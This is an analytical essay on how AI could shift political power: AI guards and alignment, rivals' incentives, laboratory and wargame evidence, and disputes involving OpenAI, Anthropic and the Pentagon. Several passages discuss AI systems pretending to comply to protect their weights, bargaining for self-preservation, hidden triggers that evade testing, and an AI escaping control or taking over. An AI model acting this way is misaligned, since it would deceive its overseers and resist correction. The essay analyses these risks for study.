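The appeal of AI guards to a controller depends entirely on *alignment*, which here means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its controller intends. Forethought acknowledges that nobody has solved this problem, and that people currently understand how to predict and control advanced AI less well than they understand other people. If developers keep building more systems, and more capable ones, without solving it, Forethought expects that humans may permanently lose power to AI.

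An unreliable AI system brings back the guardianship dilemma. It might know more than the controller about the enemies it advises on, which is the situation McMahon and Slantchev consider dangerous. In the worked example, the general has the strongest reason to rebel when the enemy has almost disappeared. Similarly, a controller that used AI to defeat all its rivals might remove the threat that had kept its AI cooperative.

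The comparison is inexact because an AI system may want something other than to rule, and may not fear what the enemy would do to it. If it expected a conqueror to keep running it, it would have little reason to defend its current controller, like Paine's competent army. A system that obeys anyone with the right password will also obey someone who has stolen that password.

McMahon and Slantchev think a ruler is better protected by a competent general with few resources than by an incompetent one, since competence costs the ruler nothing. Rulers are often said to choose incompetent generals instead. In the model, a general with twice the competence and half the resources has the same chance of success. A controller could similarly use a highly capable AI system but restrict its access to networks, money and weapons. But an AI system good at hacking might acquire resources that nobody gave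 it, so a controller would have difficulty limiting its resources separately from its capability.

If a controller's AI is unreliable, the controller has less power than its rivals fear, but this may not reassure them. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that the AI will become powerful enough to dominate the world, and a 60% chance that the controller would then use it to do so. If the AI always obeys, the rival faces a 30% risk of domination. If an AI that powerful has a 30% chance of disobeying and taking over itself, the risk from the controller falls to 21%, but the AI adds another 15%, for a total of 36%. Even if the rival fully believed a promise of restraint from the controller, the 15% risk would remain.

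Rendall and colleagues observe that a state with a decisive advantage might replace the present system of independent states with a hierarchy. If superintelligence escaped human control, they write, it "might itself become the hierarch". They cite Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh's *Bounding Superpowers* (2024), which connects the control of superintelligence with republican constitutionalism, a tradition that restrains rulers by dividing power.

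Elsner similarly compares superintelligence, which is often treated as unprecedented, to states, which also combine many different minds to achieve things that no individual could. States have the same problem of getting agents to serve those who employ them. They also show *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of actors with different goals to seek the same means, such as money and security. Elsner suggests that checks and balances, and legitimacy in the philosopher Hannah Arendt's sense, could restrain artificial systems as they restrain states. Legitimacy restrains a state because its conduct depends partly on what its constituents will accept.

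### One flaw in every copy

Checks and balances work in a state because its officials differ. Suppose a ruler needs at least half of his 1,000 guards to stay loyal, and each has an independent 5% chance of betraying him. About 50 will betray him, and he is almost certainly safe. If the guards are instead 1,000 copies of one AI system, and there is a 5% chance that the system has a flaw that makes it disloyal in a crisis, he has a 5% chance of losing all of them at once.

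Disloyal copies of an AI system might not need to communicate to act together. A human officer who wants to rebel has to guess what the others will do, whereas copies in similar situations will tend to make the same choice. The uncertainty that stops many coups would then protect the controller much less.

Rivals therefore have more to gain from finding a weakness. A foreign spy who bribes one general still has to bribe the next one, but an instruction that makes one copy of an AI guard change sides may work on every copy. A rival with stolen weights could search for such an instruction privately. This makes theft useful even to a state that lacks the chips to run the model at scale.

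Forethought suggests having many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds judge a question separately, then following the majority. This would correct for random drift in their values, but not for a flaw they all shared. Buying systems from several developers would reduce that risk, but each developer would then have some power over the controller, much as the commanders of separate regiments have over a king.

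### Bargaining with the system itself

If an AI system has aims of its own, others can try to deter it or make a deal with it, which would make a form of defection possible again. A rival might offer the controller's AI more computing power, or promise not to retrain it, in return for its help. The controller would then have to outbid the rival to keep its most important supporter, the AI, just as leaders in selectorate theory must outbid challengers to keep theirs.

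*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that threatening to modify or terminate an AI can control it only if the AI in some functional sense values its own preservation and humans can keep a permanent advantage over it in information and physical power. A system that didn't care about being switched off would ignore the threat, and one with a copy hidden elsewhere would have less to lose. A system that values its own preservation might only pretend to comply, to protect its weights from modification.

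*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with an evolutionary model. In the model, humans penalise unwanted behaviour by making fewer copies of the systems that show it. Alignment spreads when this penalty outweighs the disadvantage of being aligned. But a stronger penalty can also favour systems that only look aligned, or that replicate where humans can't interfere.

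Suppose a system loses 2 points by really aligning, 1 by pretending to, and 3 as a penalty for open disobedience. Humans also impose this penalty on any pretenders they catch. If they catch none, pretending is the system's best option because a pretender loses only 1 point, however harsh the penalty is. If they catch half, a pretender loses 1 + 1.5, or 2.5 points on average, so real alignment is better.

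An AI system's promises would be easier to check than a human's in some ways. Forethought expects that testers could run copies of the system in simulated crises, examine their internal computations and compare what they did with what they had promised. But testers cannot create every situation. A system could behave well until it saw the factors of a particular number that was too large for any tester to factorise. It could verify the factors immediately, but testers could not have found them to use in a test. Supervisors could watch the system closely whenever such an input appeared, but they would have to notice the input and be able to stop the system.

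Even an AI system's honest promise might not last if later training changed the system's aims. The AI would also have reason to distrust humans, because its developers could alter it after it had kept its side of the bargain, or test it with a false offer.

An AI that no longer needed to bargain might still treat humans moderately. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* argues that competition between several superintelligences would restrain them if humans could move from one to another. A single superintelligence might behave like a rational autocrat, who preserves his subjects' output to keep taking a share of it. For example, if humans produce 100 a year, a ruler who takes everything once gets 100 and leaves nothing to tax. A ruler who takes 40 every year, and values each year's take at 0.9 times the previous year's, gets a total worth 400.

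This argument holds only if what people produce is worth the resources they use. If AI systems could produce more with the same land and energy, a superintelligence might have no economic reason to keep people alive. A human controller with an AI workforce might also have little economic reason to care about other people. Competition between AI systems offers more protection, provided the rivals want what humans have to offer and don't agree to share control.

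AI could also help human rivals keep promises to each other. Forethought proposes that states with conflicting aims might jointly design an AI system to enforce a compromise and give it the military power to do so. None of them could later break the agreement without defeating the system. This would address the commitment problem more directly than a treaty does, but every party would first have to be sure that the system was aligned and had no secret loyalties. If they were wrong, they would all be subject to a well-armed enforcer that didn't serve the compromise.

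The comparisons with human politics come out as follows.

| Feature of human politics | Does it hold for AI? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rulers must pay their supporters | Fails as AI replaces people, if the AI is aligned | Loyal systems have no separate interests to buy off |
| Guards can depose or abandon a ruler | Depends on alignment | A loyal system has no wish to, while a disloyal one may know more than its controller |
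| Officers join the side they expect to win | Fails | Obedient systems follow their instructions, and disloyal copies may act alike without signals |
| A ruler's death opens a contest | Depends on alignment | Loyal systems could continue to carry out the ruler's wishes |
| Threatened neighbours form coalitions | Holds, if they have time | They can pool chips and researchers, but a growing lead may outpace them |
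| Insiders leak secrets | Fails as staff numbers shrink | Few people know, though a stolen AI adviser may reveal how the system behaves |
| Guards fail separately | Fails for copies | A shared flaw can affect all of them together |
| Threats deter a potential rebel | Depends on alignment and on what the system values | It may have nothing to lose, or may pretend to comply |

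## What experiments, simulation exercises and surveys show

The case for fearing preventive action depends on people looking ahead, noticing that an opponent is about to grow stronger, and acting on it even at some loss to themselves. This is hard to check in historical records, because archives seldom show how heavily a government weighed the distant future against the next few months. In a laboratory, experimenters can set the odds and the time horizon and pay participants according to how well they do.

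### Bargaining with someone who will soon be stronger

*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) turned Fearon's model of preventive war into a two-player game. In each round, player A proposes how to split a resource. If B accepts, they go on to the next round. If B refuses, both pay a cost and a lottery gives the whole resource to one of them. Both players know that B's odds in that lottery will get worse. They also know the chance of another round, which Tingley set at 30% in some games and 70% in others.

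The table shows why that chance matters. Its numbers are illustrative, except for Tingley's two probabilities. The resource is worth 1 per round, fighting reduces B's payoff by 0.5, and B's chance of winning the lottery is 70% in this round and 10% in every later round.

| Chance of another round | Rounds B can expect, counting this one | Value to B of fighting now | Most B can get by accepting |
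| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1 |

B should take a good offer when another round is unlikely, because the bad rounds probably won't happen, but should fight when another round is likely, because fighting is then worth more than even the whole of today's resource.

Tingley's participants behaved roughly as the model predicts. Bargaining broke down more often when the game was likely to continue, especially after participants had gained experience with it. The effect of experience strengthens the result, because practice should have reduced fighting if confusion had been the cause.

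People usually cooperate more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when they expect to keep playing for longer, although some early experiments found little effect. The agreement that Abraham and colleagues describe relies on this effect. Tingley found the opposite because one player's bargaining strength was about to fall. Two equal states that expect to deal with each other for decades have a reason to cooperate, but the same prospect should alarm a state that expects to fall behind.

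Tingley also cites the political scientists Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy, who think elected leaders tend to have short time horizons and so have less reason to use force against a distant threat. This is mildly reassuring about democracies facing a slow shift in power, but it would not be if AI advanced fast enough for the whole shift to happen within one term of office.

Kai Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) compared two standard explanations for war, the commitment problem and private information (one side knowing something relevant that the other doesn't). The commitment problem sharply increased conflict. When power was about to shift, adding private information made no significant difference.

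Quek's finding about private information applies to games in which a shift in power is coming, so it doesn't necessarily count against proposals to calm rivals by letting them watch the controller's progress. With AI, much of rivals' uncertainty is about whether such a shift is coming at all, and good information could show that it isn't. *Rationalist Experiments on War* also includes an analysis of Japan's calculations on the eve of the Pacific War, the case that Mueller cites.

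*Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems* (2017) reports two more laboratory experiments, which recorded participants' skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, while their bargaining power changed. The results also support the part of the theory about people's willingness to reject offers. Researchers have therefore observed the basic behaviour in several experiments with different designs, while most claims about AI rivalry lack such support.

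### When people kept the peace

The size and timing of the rising side's offers seem to matter a great deal. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that high fighting costs almost eliminated preventive wars in their experiment, as long as the rising power's first offer was large enough. The example above shows how high costs and a large offer can work together. If fighting costs B 1.5 instead of 0.5, and another round is 70% likely, fighting is worth about 0.8 to B, so B should accept an offer of 0.9 but refuse an even split.

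A controller that relies on the horrors of war to protect it, and shares nothing in the meantime, meets only one of these conditions. It may not meet even that one if rivals can turn to sabotage or theft, which would harm them less than war.

In *War and Peace*, Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025) asked players to choose between keeping the status quo and challenging a rival. Conflict was most common when economic prospects were declining and least common when they were improving. This is in slight tension with Tingley's result, because a richer future also gives people more to fight over. A possible explanation is that people who expect to do well anyway see less need to risk a conflict.

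If the pattern carries over to states, a controller could make itself safer by making its rivals richer. AI might enrich them through cheap medicine or better software. But it might also destroy industries that some countries depend on, leaving those countries in the condition that produced the most conflict.

People also keep promises more often than the most pessimistic version of the theory predicts. *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* reports that participants often avoided conflict by sticking to the outcome of a settlement procedure, although no contract bound them to it. A leader's promise of restraint may therefore have some credibility even without a penalty for breaking it. How much is unclear, because the participants gave up only a modest payment to keep their word, whereas a leader could be giving up permanent dominance.

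Small stakes limit what all these experiments can show about governments. Participants also receive clear odds, while a government would have to guess them and then persuade its own ministries and generals.

Players in these games also cannot trade safety for speed, which is the central choice in most AI race models. The games test the argument about preventive war but provide little evidence on whether people would cut corners as the teams in Armstrong's model do. To test that, experimenters would need to have people play the race model for money. They could also test the claim that knowing competitors' capabilities makes a race more dangerous, by telling only some groups how capable their competitors are.

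### A race around a table in Paris

Simulation exercises are less controlled than experiments but can represent richer situations. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI and geopolitics, teams play powers competing to build AGI. They decide how to spend limited resources, and a moderator tells them the results.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a role-playing session in Paris with 12 academics, AI researchers and former government officials. Within an hour, the team playing the United States had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are.

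The teams in the game distrusted each other and kept racing. When breakthroughs brought human-level systems within reach by 2027, nobody spent anything on safety research that turn, and the moderator warned them that a catastrophe was now only a matter of time. One team eventually deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control and killed everyone.

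The players chose the blockade, the lack of spending on safety and the risky deployment. The rapid progress, the effect of the blockade on Taiwan and the end of the world came from the rules and the moderator. As TIME points out, the game's creators believe that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous, and they built this belief into the rules. The ending is therefore not evidence that AI is dangerous.

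The players' choices are somewhat better evidence about rivals, since experienced people neglected safety even after a warning. But they were playing a game about a race and faced no real consequences. The moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, said he wanted players to come away more aware of how fast things could go wrong, a sensible aim for training but poorly suited to measuring behavior.

One session is also only an anecdote. Over repeated sessions, the game's facilitators have seen players try to accumulate researchers, computing power and data. They report that disruptions to the chip supply slow AI progress without stopping it and make the situation less stable, though this may be due to the game's rules as much as to the players. They have also noticed that, in the game, American technology firms and the country's leaders often quarrel over autonomous weapons, then settle with a change of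 policy or a transfer of resources. In these cases, the state bargains with its developers rather than trying to take control of them.

The US government has run similar exercises in private. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told TIME that in 2022 he started a planning process across several departments to prepare for the possible arrival of AGI. At meetings in the White House Situation Room, officials tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves and played them against each other. The details are classified, and Sullivan won't disclose how the exercises ended.

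### Advising the president after AGI

RAND has run by far the larger programme. In October 2025, Rich Girven counted 52 sessions over the previous year, which used nine crisis scenarios and totalled more than 1,400 player hours. Each session lasts two hours, so the average group had about 13 people. Participants play the senior officials who advise the US president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The officials' staffs present courses of action, and the group recommends one.

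The Two Moonshots scenario, which Predd and colleagues ran six times, is about a rival's bid for concentrated control. In it, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

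Participants who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's AI programme or speed up the American one. Those who stressed safety tended to favour an understanding with Beijing, even if it meant giving up some of the American advantage. The two groups disagreed about the size of the shared danger, and the race models differ on the same point.

Participants also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they defined "AGI" differently. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. This is worrying because those procedures give people a chance to point out that the intelligence is wrong. Participants recognised the problem and wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether reaching AGI first would give a lasting advantage.

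The company's request put them in a similar position at home, because they had to decide whether to believe its claim before deciding how to help. The help under discussion included investment, looser energy regulation and access to sensitive or even classified data. A company that expects this reaction has an incentive to declare AGI early.

These results don't prove that belief in a first-mover advantage makes people aggressive. Participants already held their beliefs when they arrived, and those who were hawkish about China may have been more inclined to believe in the advantage. A better test would be to randomly assign groups an intelligence briefing in which the lead is expected either to last or to vanish within months.

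The exercise also has no team playing China, whose moves are set by the scenario. It can therefore show how American advisers might react to a rival, but not how the rival would respond to them. Participants may find a blockade or a cyberattack more attractive when no opposing team can retaliate.

Six sessions are also too few to estimate how often a group would choose any given option. If all six groups had rejected sabotage, for example, the true chance of a group choosing it could still be as high as 39%, because at that rate six groups in a row would reject it about once in twenty tries. RAND's 52 sessions don't help much, because they average fewer than six per scenario. RAND ran one scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times. It begins with a massive cyberattack that the government struggles to trace, which is roughly how covert sabotage would look to its victim, but four sessions are too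 few to show how often the victim would retaliate against the wrong country. The exercises are more useful for finding options and disagreements that officials haven't considered than for predicting what officials will do.

### Language models as players

Researchers have begun to use language models in place of human players because they can run hundreds of games for the price of one in-person seminar. In one such game, described in War on the Rocks, two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, faced a military confrontation over an old border dispute. The designers expected escalation, based on earlier work by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues and by Kenneth Payne, but the two states avoided war, although they did stage nuclear demonstrations. When the designers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the states again avoided war and staged no demonstrations.

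This is weak evidence against the theory of preventive war, because the theory concerns a shift in power that is still to come, and Red was already stronger when the second game began. Both states also set their own agendas in the first two games. The designers instructed Red to settle the dispute on its own terms only in a third game, so the first two are a poor guide to how a government would act if it had already decided that it must not come second.

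*AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* (DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L, 2026) simulates Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek competing for computing power, capital and influence in yearly turns, with each company's own language model making its decisions. The idea is neat, but it is hard to see why a model should behave like its developer's board. Claude, for example, has no shareholders to satisfy and nothing to lose if Anthropic runs out of money. If a developer trains its model to sound cautious, the simulated company may be cautious too, even if the real one is reckless.

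Such games are also doubtful evidence about governments for other reasons. The models were trained on a great deal of human writing about crises, including novels and strategy papers, and may be reproducing how people write about war. A small change in the instructions may change the outcome. A thousand games with one model are closer to one person playing a thousand times than to a sample of a thousand governments, so a large number of runs can make a result look much more reliable than it is. The games would be more directly relevant if governments began to take advice from the same models in real crises, because a model's tendency to escalate would then add to the danger.

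### What polls ask about superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported developing it. The institute's polling found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports this figure and says that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated it. The second poll is useful because the institute has an interest in the answer and two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the institute.

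The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that the proposed ban would have the United States stop alone, which would only hand China an advantage. It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The 64% figure doesn't resolve this objection. A voter who wants both countries to stop, but would rather race than stop alone, could agree with the poll's statement, and so could a voter who wants America to stop whatever China does. The first voter is in a trust dilemma and would support a treaty that inspectors could enforce, but only the second would support a ban without such a treaty.

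To tell these voters apart, a pollster would have to ask what the United States should do if China continued and what it should do if China stopped. The pollster could also ask whether it matters who is ahead, since a person might accept an American company's monopoly but want to sabotage a Chinese one.

Earlier polls have the same limitation. In 2023, 43% of respondents to a YouGov poll were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and about 60% of people supported a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats such polls, together with open letters and government actions, as signs that people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful. That may be true, but the polls are weak evidence of any trend, because the 60% support for a short pause in 2023 and the 64% support for a conditional ban in 2025 came from different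 questions.

Surveys of AI researchers come closer to supplying the inputs for race models, because they give numerical estimates of the risk. The paper uses data covering more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The model's assumption that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe is based partly on this range. The survey answers concern what the technology might do, and a researcher could give the same answer whether one company or twenty controlled the systems. The survey of 272 experts on AI risks did cover concentrated power, but only as a danger to be ranked beside others, so it does not show what states and firms outside a monopoly would do.

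The respondents are also mostly the wrong people to ask about a rival's incentives. Americans live in the country that leads in AI, so their opinions are mainly evidence about whether the leader might restrain itself. A few officials in a rival government would decide whether to sabotage an American data centre or steal a model, and those officials don't answer polls and might not answer truthfully if they did.

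## How rival firms and factions have behaved

Foreign officials rarely disclose how they would respond to a rival's lead in AI, but OpenAI's founders discussed the question in emails that are now public. OpenAI published some of them in 2024, after Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued the company, and others came out as court exhibits. The selection is probably not neutral, because both sides were fighting a lawsuit.

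### The founding of OpenAI

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. This is the first message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Google owned DeepMind, the laboratory led by Demis Hassabis. Later that year Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI.

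Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In an email that OpenAI released, he estimated that DeepMind's chance of success was rising every year, though it might not pass 50% within two or three years. In the race models, such fear of a rival's victory is high enmity, and OpenAI's founders responded by entering the race.

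The emails also suggest ordinary ambition. According to Fortune (2024), Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted to announce $1 billion so that OpenAI wouldn't sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook. He also wrote that OpenAI had to hire the best people or "get whipped by Deepmind". PC Gamer raises the possibility that the founders distrusted Hassabis himself, or that they simply didn't want Google to own the technology.

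The fear may also have been mistaken. Nando de Freitas, a researcher who reported to Hassabis at the time, calls most of the emails' claims about DeepMind "absolute rubbish", according to The Decoder. He says that DeepMind opened its laboratories to Musk and others, and that they abused its openness. If he is right, openness did not reassure these rivals, and they raced against an imaginary danger, much as the Manhattan Project's scientists raced against a German bomb.

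Two years later, the same fear divided the founders. They had concluded that OpenAI needed far more money for computing power and were negotiating over a for-profit company. The Decoder reports that, by OpenAI's account, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. On 20 September 2017, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever objected that this could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. They reminded him that all of them had feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, and argued that it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

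Musk had said he didn't want such control. In an email quoted by Futurism, Sutskever and Brockman replied that he might keep it anyway once the company made real progress, "despite current intent to the contrary". Patell and Guest describe the same type-shift problem between states. Sutskever and Brockman also had their own positions to protect, but they questioned Altman's motives in the same email, which makes it harder to dismiss their objection as a manoeuvre on his behalf.

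Musk called the email "the final straw" and told them to leave or to continue as a non-profit. He left OpenAI in 2018. According to Fortune, OpenAI says he had tried and failed to make it part of his company Tesla. In 2023 he launched a competitor, xAI, which now belongs to another of his companies, SpaceX. Sutskever left in 2024 and founded another competitor. Fear of a single controller therefore helped increase the number of developers, which usually makes a race more dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

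Musk's lawsuit could have changed who controlled OpenAI without his having to build a better system. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charitable mission, and he asked the court to remove Altman, reverse OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and award up to $150 billion in damages. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the verdict. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to the Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Musk said he would appeal, and one antitrust question remained open after the verdict.

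OpenAI's lawyer called Musk's lawsuit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk could have sincerely feared Altman's control and also wanted to hurt a competitor, and the remedies he sought would have served both motives. The trial revealed text messages in which Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, were apparently conspiring against OpenAI, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026). Two weaker firms that combine against a stronger one behave like states balancing against an empire, though commercial rivalry would be enough to explain this case.

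In June another federal judge dismissed a suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets. She ruled that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take them, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports. So far, lawsuits have not been an effective way to gain control over OpenAI.

### Five days in November 2023

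A faction inside OpenAI came much closer to succeeding. On 17 November 2023 the company's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Sutskever was one of the directors who voted for the dismissal. The board had clear legal authority because it governed the non-profit that controlled the company. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which offered to hire them. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

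Futurism suggests that fears of one person's control, similar to those in the 2017 quarrel, may have moved Sutskever against Altman, but this is a guess. The board publicly complained about Altman's honesty. At Musk's trial, lawyers cited an account by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. The two explanations are hard to separate because a board can't limit its chief executive's power if it can't believe what he tells it.

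The episode is better evidence about how people win such contests than about why they start them. The directors had the votes, but the company was worth little without its staff. Forethought treats the staff's ability to resign as a check on a developer's leaders, yet here the threat of resignation protected the leader from the directors who formally oversaw him. The employees also had financial reasons to support him, since many held shares and the company was preparing a share sale that would let them cash some in.

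Three days after the dismissal, Sutskever signed the employees' letter and said he regretted his part in the board's decision. He may have changed sides once he saw who was going to win, like an officer in Singh's account of coups, or he may have wanted to keep the company together. If AI systems had already been doing most of OpenAI's research, the board might have prevailed.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

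In their 2026 dispute, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) each feared the other's control over Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to add an "any lawful use" term to its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion.

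The department said it feared that a private company could decide what the armed forces' software would do. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The department told the court that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic still shaped the model's behaviour through training after selling the government access.

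The main competing explanation is that the Pentagon was retaliating against Anthropic. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one that the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its supply chain. The majority said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the question was what the company did, not why (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

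The two rulings concern different laws. The California court read one as requiring the supplier to have a bad motive, and the Washington majority held that the other doesn't. The department could therefore have reasonably feared losing control over its own software and also wanted to punish the company. Neither court said how much each motive contributed.

OpenAI works for the same department with similar limits. According to the company's July 2026 principles, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its contracts bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. If that description is accurate, the limits alone can't explain why the department expelled Anthropic. OpenAI also said that companies should help inform decisions about military use but not make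 them alone. The department's quarrel with Anthropic seems to have been at least partly about who had the final say.

The Pentagon could break with Anthropic because it had other suppliers. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude in classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). A state that depended on a single developer could not have dropped it so easily, and would have had more reason to take it over. The episode supports the argument that concentration encourages capture, but only indirectly, since nobody has observed the same dispute with a monopolist.

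Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the exclusion still applies to the defence department and its contractors' work for it, but other parts of the federal government may use Claude.

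Outside groups have backed both sides in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials told the court that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026). *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump used Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI to support the Pentagon. A developer that publicises its technology's dangers, perhaps to win support for regulation, can give the state a reason to demand control.

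### The White House Accord

Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic in its dispute with the administration. The companies promised internal controls over their frontier models and outside audits. The government had excluded Anthropic from its military supply chain while bargaining with it over safety, so a rival may use pressure and negotiation at the same time.

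The Accord is voluntary, but according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), such promises can shape what courts and regulators later consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. A company that neglects its audits might then face a cost in a future lawsuit. This is a weak form of tying hands, since nobody can say in advance how large the cost would be.

In December the signatories accepted dates for some of their promises. According to CNA, besides hiring auditors, they agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by then and review compliance. The controls should ensure, among other things, that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. A committee drawn from a company's own board is less independent than an outside regulator, but it could give a worried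 faction inside the company a formal place to object.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He said it would consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Its members commissioned a report on AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

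The force's leaders also warned AI companies that they would not tolerate delays in reporting incidents. Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. So they were openly responding to AI systems that misbehave, and there is little sign that they meant to limit the power of the companies' owners. The companies had their own reason to cooperate, since a voluntary agreement may postpone a binding law.

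Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the force's vice chairs, will build the system through which companies report breaches, hacks and other failures. Anthropic may therefore have to report its mistakes to an official of the department it is fighting in court. That gives it a reason to report as little as it can, which is the opposite of what the force wants. A reporting system run by a body with no stake in the dispute would avoid this problem.

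### When competitors make a pause expensive

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company will adopt as its models become more dangerous. In earlier versions, the company promised to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in February 2026 that version 3.0 had dropped that promise, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

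The leader in the model by Armstrong and colleagues behaves in much the same way. The new condition makes sense if a pause would only let a less careful company take the lead. But as Tan pointed out, every developer tends to think it is more careful than its competitors, and the company has a lot of discretion over what counts as "significant". Anthropic could also have lost customers and investment because of the old promise, so safety and revenue concerns would both favour the change.

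The new policy took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Despite the shared date, competition is a more plausible explanation for the change than government pressure, because a company doesn't rewrite a long safety policy in an afternoon, and the Pentagon's demand concerned military use, which is a different question.

OpenAI moved more directly to deny a rival access to its models. Cursor makes a popular program for writing software with AI, and customers could choose OpenAI's models to run it. SpaceX then bought Cursor, making it part of the same group as xAI, a competitor of OpenAI. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it intended to end the program's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date.

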